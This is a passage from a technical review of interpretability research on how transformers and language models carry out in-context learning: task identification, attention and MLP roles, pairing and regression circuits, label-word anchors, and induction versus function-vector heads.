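In lookup, the model can copy the answer from the prompt. *Beyond Induction Heads* examines what happens when it has to work out which task the examples come from. Every task assigns labels to the same items in its own way:

```
item        A    B    C
task 1      0    1    2
task 2      1    2    0
```

In the prompt "A 1 B 2 C", the examples come from task 2, so the answer is 0, a label that doesn't appear in the prompt. The model must use the examples to identify the task and then recall the label from its weights.

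The main experiments used three tasks, 64 classes, 32 labels and four example pairs. The model had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP that chose the label. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and each time the attention maps changed too:

| Information used | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 30–40% | query attends to itself | query attends to itself |
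| Query and labels | about 75% | query attends to labels | query attends to itself |
| Query and whole pairs | 100% | labels attend to their items | query attends to labels |

The researchers tracked three measures in each layer: the query's weight on itself, its total weight on the labels, and the average weight from a label to its own item. Uniform attention would give 0.11, 0.44 and 0.26. The measures changed at the same times as the accuracy. Separately, the researchers restricted models from the start to the attention patterns of one stage. Models restricted to an earlier stage levelled off at that stage's accuracy, while those with the final pattern went straight to 100%.

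In the intermediate stage, the labels alone can rule out an answer, even though they don't show which item each one belongs to. In the example, C's label must be 2 or 0, depending on the task. If no two items in a task share a label, the 2 in the prompt belongs to some other item, so C's label must be 0.

With two tasks, four examples and M classes that all have different labels, the wrong candidate appears in the prompt with probability 4/(M − 1). Otherwise the model has to guess between the two, which gives

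```
accuracy  =  1/2 + 2/(M − 1)
```

The formula predicts an accuracy of 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the label-only attention pattern matched these predictions closely. The formula can't explain the 75% in the main experiment, which had many more classes. But in that experiment classes share labels, and labels are assigned at random, so some are more common in one task than in another. This probably gives the model another clue.

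As a further check, the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples in each prompt. Accuracy on shuffled prompts rose when the label-only stage began, as we would expect from a circuit that ignores which item a label belongs to.

The final circuit begins with the same pairing as an induction head, but the query attends to the labels in general instead of to a single match. This resembles a task vector, except that the model has no MLP between its attention layers. If the second layer weighted the paired columns equally, it would add up the items and labels separately and lose the pairing. These sums would usually still identify the task, because different random assignments rarely give the same four items the same set of labels. Perfect accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the pairs, even though the first-layer map shows that it forms them.

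Changes in the data can remove stages. With 128 or 256 classes, the labels rule out so few answers that the model skips the label-only stage. When items vary a lot within a class, memorising labels is difficult and the model skips both early stages. With 16 or more examples, it reaches 100% accuracy in one jump. If one task is much more common than the others, the model first memorises that task's labels, but for the rare tasks it goes directly to the final circuit.

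Extra heads make the stages of learning hard to see in the accuracy curve. In a model with two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly while one head kept attending to the query and the other passed through the label-only pattern before developing the final circuit. A smooth accuracy curve therefore doesn't rule out abrupt changes in the underlying circuits.

### What the MLPs store

Text can often continue either generically or in a way that depends on the prompt. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is always plausible, but if Mary appeared earlier, her name may be a better guess. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, reproduced this conflict by changing the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues. In their version, the trigger is followed half the time by a character specific to that sequence, and otherwise by a generic character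 that is the same in every sequence.

A two-layer model with MLPs correctly learned to give the generic character a probability of about one half. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP from the trained model, the model gave the sequence's own character a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend to that character where it followed earlier triggers and to avoid the generic one. Attention therefore supplied the answer from the prompt, and the second MLP supplied the generic answer.

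Within a few training steps, the model predicted the generic character almost every time, and the induction head formed later. To explain this, Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified model with a linear layer in place of the MLP and one attention layer whose input at each position already includes the previous token. The linear layer receives the trigger directly at the final position, so it gets a clear signal from the first gradient step. The attention layer initially averages over the whole sequence, so its signal is weaker by a factor of about the vocabulary size. That signal stands out from the noise only if the number of training sequences is at least on the order of the vocabulary size.

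Once the linear layer has learned the generic answer, the next gradient step makes the attention layer give more weight to characters that follow the trigger. The attention layer gives the generic character less weight than the others that follow the trigger.

In models without MLPs, the attention layer's value matrix stored both kinds of information, with the generic association in a small, separable part of the matrix. Removing this part restored the answer from the prompt, as long as the generic character was not too frequent.

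MLPs sometimes depend on information that attention collects from the prompt. The generic character depends only on the trigger, so an MLP at the final position can store it without attention. In pair memorisation, the second MLP also stores associations from training, but it needs a task vector, which attention collects from the prompt, to select the right one.

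## Evidence from deeper transformers and language models

A two-layer model has one attention layer for gathering information and one for using it. A model with dozens of layers could spread each job over many layers, repeat it, or solve the task in another way. Some of the evidence on deeper models comes from interventions. The rest comes from probes, similarity measures and attention weights, which can't establish that the model uses the information they locate.

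### Rescaling the inputs before regression

*How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (Chen, Zhao and Zou, 2024) studies sparse linear regression, where most entries of θ are zero. Its prompts use the merged format. Each input has 16 entries, only four of which affect the label, and the labels contain noise.

They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the error rose. In the first layer, all heads mattered to a similar degree. In each later layer, one head mattered much more than the others. They compared heads only within a layer, so these results don't show which layer matters most. They then kept all first-layer heads but only one head in each later layer, and fine-tuned this smaller model. It performed almost as well as the original and better than a model with a single head in every layer. One head per later layer is therefore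 enough, but the other heads may still have contributed to the original model, because fine-tuning can compensate for their removal.

To explain the pattern, Chen and colleagues propose that the model preprocesses the inputs and then optimises. The first layer multiplies each input entry by that entry's average product with the label, and each later layer performs one step of gradient descent on the rescaled inputs. Here is a small example with θ = (2, 0):

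```
              input     label    rescaled input
example 1    (1,  1)      2          (2, 0)
example 2    (1, -1)      2          (2, 0)
query        (3,  1)      ?          (6, 0)

average of entry × label:    first entry  (2 + 2)/2 = 2
                             second entry (2 − 2)/2 = 0
```

The irrelevant second entry disappears. Gradient descent on the rescaled examples finds the weights (1, 0) and correctly predicts 6. With more entries and random inputs, the irrelevant entries shrink but don't disappear.

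The two averages form the same vector that one step of gradient descent produces. A one-layer model uses this vector to make its prediction, but here the vector only determines which entries the later layers should rely on. The first layer therefore gathers information across examples, but it does not pair inputs with labels, because the merged format has already done so.

Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with hand-set weights can carry out this procedure with d heads in the first layer and one in each later layer. If θ has s non-zero entries and the inputs are standard Gaussian, the error is at most of order s/N + ds²/N², ignoring logarithms. Least squares and ordinary gradient descent have an error of at least order d/N once N is well above d. Assuming equal constants, preprocessing would give a lower error from about 22 examples onwards when d = 16 and s = 4.

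The evidence that trained models rescale their inputs in this way is indirect. Chen and colleagues took the first layer's output columns for unlabelled inputs, supplied the correct labels, and ran gradient descent on them. Columns from models with four or eight heads gave a lower error than those from a one-head model. The first layer thus makes the inputs easier to learn from, but transformations other than rescaling could have the same effect.

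### Regression on a stored representation

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the separate format with a causal mask in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*. Each label is w·Φ(x) plus noise, where Φ is a small neural network. Φ is the same in every prompt, so the model can store it in its weights, but w changes between prompts, so the model has to learn it in context from the examples. Transformers with 12 layers and eight heads per layer came close to the lowest possible error with up to 40 examples of 20 entries each.

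Guo and colleagues used linear probes to find out where each quantity becomes available. In the clearest case, Φ had four layers and the order was:

```
               column of x_i     column of y_i
input          x_i               y_i
layer 5        Φ(x_i)            y_i
layer 6        Φ(x_i)            Φ(x_i) and y_i
layer 7 on     regression on the pairs Φ(x_i), y_i
```

Pairing now comes after several layers that transform the inputs, and regression also takes several layers. The probes recovered Φ(x_i) less accurately from the label's column than from the input's own column, so the copy seems imperfect.

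A pasting test gives stronger evidence about the upper layers. Guo and colleagues cut a trained model at the fourth layer and gave the upper part ordinary linear regression prompts, without Φ. The upper layers need their input columns in the form that the lower layers produce, so the researchers had to train a small new input layer to translate the prompts. With a one-layer transformer as the translator, the upper part reached almost the lowest possible error. The same one-layer transformer on its own had an error of 1.01, no better than ignoring the examples, as expected from the impossibility proofs for separate columns. Most of the regression must therefore happen in the upper part.

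Of two simpler translators, one converted each column separately, and the other also put x_i into the column of y_i. Both gave reasonable but clearly worse predictions, and the second was only slightly better than the first. The upper layers can apparently do some pairing themselves, and they rely on more from the lower layers than paired columns.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict the next observation in a sequence from Φ of the last three. Probing these models showed two rounds of copying. The models first brought the earlier observations together to compute Φ, then copied the result one place forward to pair it with the observation that followed.

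### Regression when examples cannot read one another

In the simplest version of the two-stage account, each label attends to its own input and the query then attends to the labels, so no example needs information from another. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether these two steps are enough for regression. They trained transformers with 4 to 12 layers on separate prompts with d = 20 and blocked all other attention links between positions throughout training.

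The restricted models learned something, since their error was well below the 20 that comes from always answering 0, but the shallower ones did much worse than unrestricted models. Adding attention links from labels to earlier labels nearly or completely closed this gap. Adding links between inputs helped less, and models with both kinds of link matched the unrestricted ones.

This makes sense because correcting for overlaps between inputs requires comparing examples with each other. A deep restricted model can partly make up for the missing links with more computation in the query's column, but a shallow one has fewer layers in which to do this.

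### Label words in language models

In a language model, each example can be a whole sentence followed by a label, such as "Review: ... Sentiment: Positive". In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether the label's column gathers information from the sentence. They studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four text classification tasks, usually with one example per class.

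Blocking label words from reading any earlier words in the first five layers changed the predictions substantially, but doing so in the last five layers had almost no effect. Blocking randomly chosen other words instead also did little. This is causal evidence that, in the early layers, label words gather information from the words before them.

Their evidence for the second stage is partly correlational. In the deeper layers, the final position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer fairly well, with a score near 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A compression test provides a more direct check. Wang and colleagues stored the label words' vectors from every layer, along with those of formatting words such as "Review:", and discarded the rest of the examples:

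| What the model can read | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full examples | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Stored vectors of label and formatting words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Stored vectors of random other words and formatting words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| Label and formatting words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The stored vectors work better than the same words as plain text, so they must contain information from the discarded sentences. Words other than the labels also hold such information. Wang and colleagues tried 20 random sets of these other words, and the set that best preserved GPT-J's answers gave an accuracy of 52.3%.

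*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) describes an extra step before pairing. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the token just before the label, often a colon, first collects a summary of the sentence. The label's column then copies this summary, and the query's final column retrieves labels whose summaries resemble its own.

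They located these steps by measuring whether texts that a column places close together are also close together in a separate sentence-encoding model. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the summary formed at the colon over roughly the first 28 layers. The summaries improved when more examples came before them, which suggests that earlier examples help the model encode later ones. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one hardly changed how many heads copied the summary, so the copying depends little on whether the label fits the sentence.

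These similarity measurements are correlational, but Cho and colleagues also found that disabling the proposed steps greatly reduced accuracy. This shows that the steps are important, but not that they are sufficient.

### Examples that inform one another

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether a chosen set of links between positions was enough for Gemma-2, a family of language models, to do five tasks, such as giving a country's capital. They kept those links and cut the others in every layer and head at once. To cut a link, they replaced the key and value vectors that one position reads from another with vectors from a prompt of random words in the same layout.

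The first set contained only the links of the simple two-stage account. The second added links between examples, from input to input, from label to label, or both. With ten examples, the 2-billion-parameter model had these accuracies:

| Task | Full model | Two-stage links only | With links between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
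| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | not needed |

The two-stage links alone are nearly enough for some tasks but fall far short on others. In the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, they gave about 80% on capitals but only 16% and 34% on capitalisation, so size alone doesn't remove the need for the other links. Links between examples operate mostly in the lower half of the network, before the final position does most of its reading.

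To find out what these links carry, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the earlier examples with others. In the capitals task, accuracy fell when the replacement inputs weren't countries or the replacement labels weren't cities, but swapping one country for another made no difference. The links pass information about the task's input and output types to later examples.

This exchange matters more when the examples are ambiguous. "Put" is both a present and a past tense, so "put → put" fits both the tense task and simple copying. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, accuracy was 95% with the full model, 56% with only the two-stage links, and 90% with a larger set of links that included some through the separators.

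Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the vectors that the final position read from the three unambiguous examples with vectors from prompts without ambiguous verbs. Accuracy fell to 46%. The same change at the seven ambiguous examples did not reduce accuracy. The vectors at the unambiguous examples must therefore carry information that the other examples are ambiguous, perhaps to override the misleading signal from those examples.

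### When the query has to match an example

In lookup, the second layer compares the query with every example. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the final position in Gemma-2 also makes this comparison when it reads the labels. They replaced either its query vectors or the labels' key vectors with those from a different prompt for the same task, which breaks any match between the query and a particular example. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points on any of the five tasks, with either three or ten examples.

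Matching isn't necessary here because the answers are already stored in the model's weights. In the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", the examples only have to indicate that the task is to name capitals, and "Lima" comes from the weights. In the person-to-sport task, the examples had to pair a person with a sport, but the wrong sport worked almost as well as the right one. In the other four tasks, the examples had to show the right relation.

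In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested three models with three to four billion parameters on prompts that used arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The models can't have memorised such a rule, so they must find examples of the query's class and copy their label.

Gao and Gao took pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied internal vectors from one prompt to the other. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt for the model Qwen3-4B, the value vectors at the label positions in layers 21–29 carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the effect ran mainly through the key vectors at those positions. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect.

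This is the same division between keys and values as in the hand-set lookup circuit, except that the stored key describes the class of the whole sentence. The query can therefore match an example that shares no words with it.

### Many heads for each job

In these models, about 20 heads in the middle layers write the class into the label's column, and about 90 heads in the upper layers read it. No single writing head accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Gao and Gao also wrote the class into the labels' columns by hand in SmolLM3-3B. Dividing the same total amount among four layers helped more than adding it all at one layer, probably because later layers process what earlier ones have written.

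To test the reading heads, they measured the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing 20 of these heads from Qwen3-4B lowered this margin by 0.74, which roughly halves the odds of the right answer. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect, and removing any one reading head lowered the margin by at most 0.09. As in the small lookup models of Singh and colleagues, removing one head at a time would make these heads' role look unimportant.

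Gao and Gao removed 17 of the 20 readers and amplified the other three fourfold, but this restored at most about half of the lost margin. They had first suspected that there are so many readers because each one can add only a little to the output. If that were the only reason, the three amplified readers should have been able to replace the rest, so the removed heads must also supply information that those three lack.

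Two other groups of heads have no counterpart in the standard two-layer circuit. About two dozen heads suppress the label that appeared most recently, which corrects a bias toward the last example. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and retrieve little from the examples. Accuracy was about 20% with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six.

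A formula like the one for attention in the hand-set lookup circuit describes the readers fairly well. If n of the N labels match the query's class, a reader's total attention to them is

```
n e^s / ( n e^s + (N − n) + r )
```

where s is the match score and r covers everything else, including the first token. Gao and Gao fitted s and r for each head on prompts with 12 examples. The formula then predicted attention in prompts with a single example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. With 18 examples it predicted too much attention for nearly every head. One head gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels in total and only 0.19 to nine, so the extra matches mostly divided a fixed amount among themselves.

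When the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", only about half of the margin depends on the examples. The other half depends on what the words mean and comes mostly from outside this circuit, including from MLPs. If the prompt swaps the two labels, the two halves nearly cancel.

### Induction heads and heads that carry a task

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are responsible for much of in-context learning in models of every size. Their evidence is strongest for small attention-only models, where removing these heads made the models benefit less from earlier text. For large models with MLPs, they relied mainly on correlations, such as in-context learning improving at about the time induction heads appear. They identified induction heads in these models by their copying behaviour because the weights are hard to analyse.

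Their measure of in-context learning was the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This shows how much a long context helps with ordinary prediction, rather than how well a model learns a task from a few examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares the two measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It also compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output describes the task.

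To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled labels and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In most of the models, adding the combined averages of the strongest heads to these prompts restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

The two kinds of heads are mostly different, but a head that scores high on one measure also tends to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt:

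| Heads removed | Effect on accuracy in models above one billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | about the same as removing random heads |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | large drop |

In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads were about equally important. On the measure based on the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Olsson and colleagues' result and this one don't contradict each other, because they concern different abilities.

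The removals also don't rule out matching in large models. The induction score is measured on repeated random tokens, so it can miss heads that match sentences by class, as Gao and Gao's readers do. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with the highest induction scores kept some readers' attention on the first token, and removing these high-scoring heads raised the margin by about one.

Both studies also followed models through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on the tasks also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop function-vector heads, but they did not test this by blocking induction during training. Gao and Gao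 found a similar order in the OLMo-2 models, which first copied repeated labels and only later matched them by class. The model with one billion parameters never began matching labels by class and didn't learn the task.
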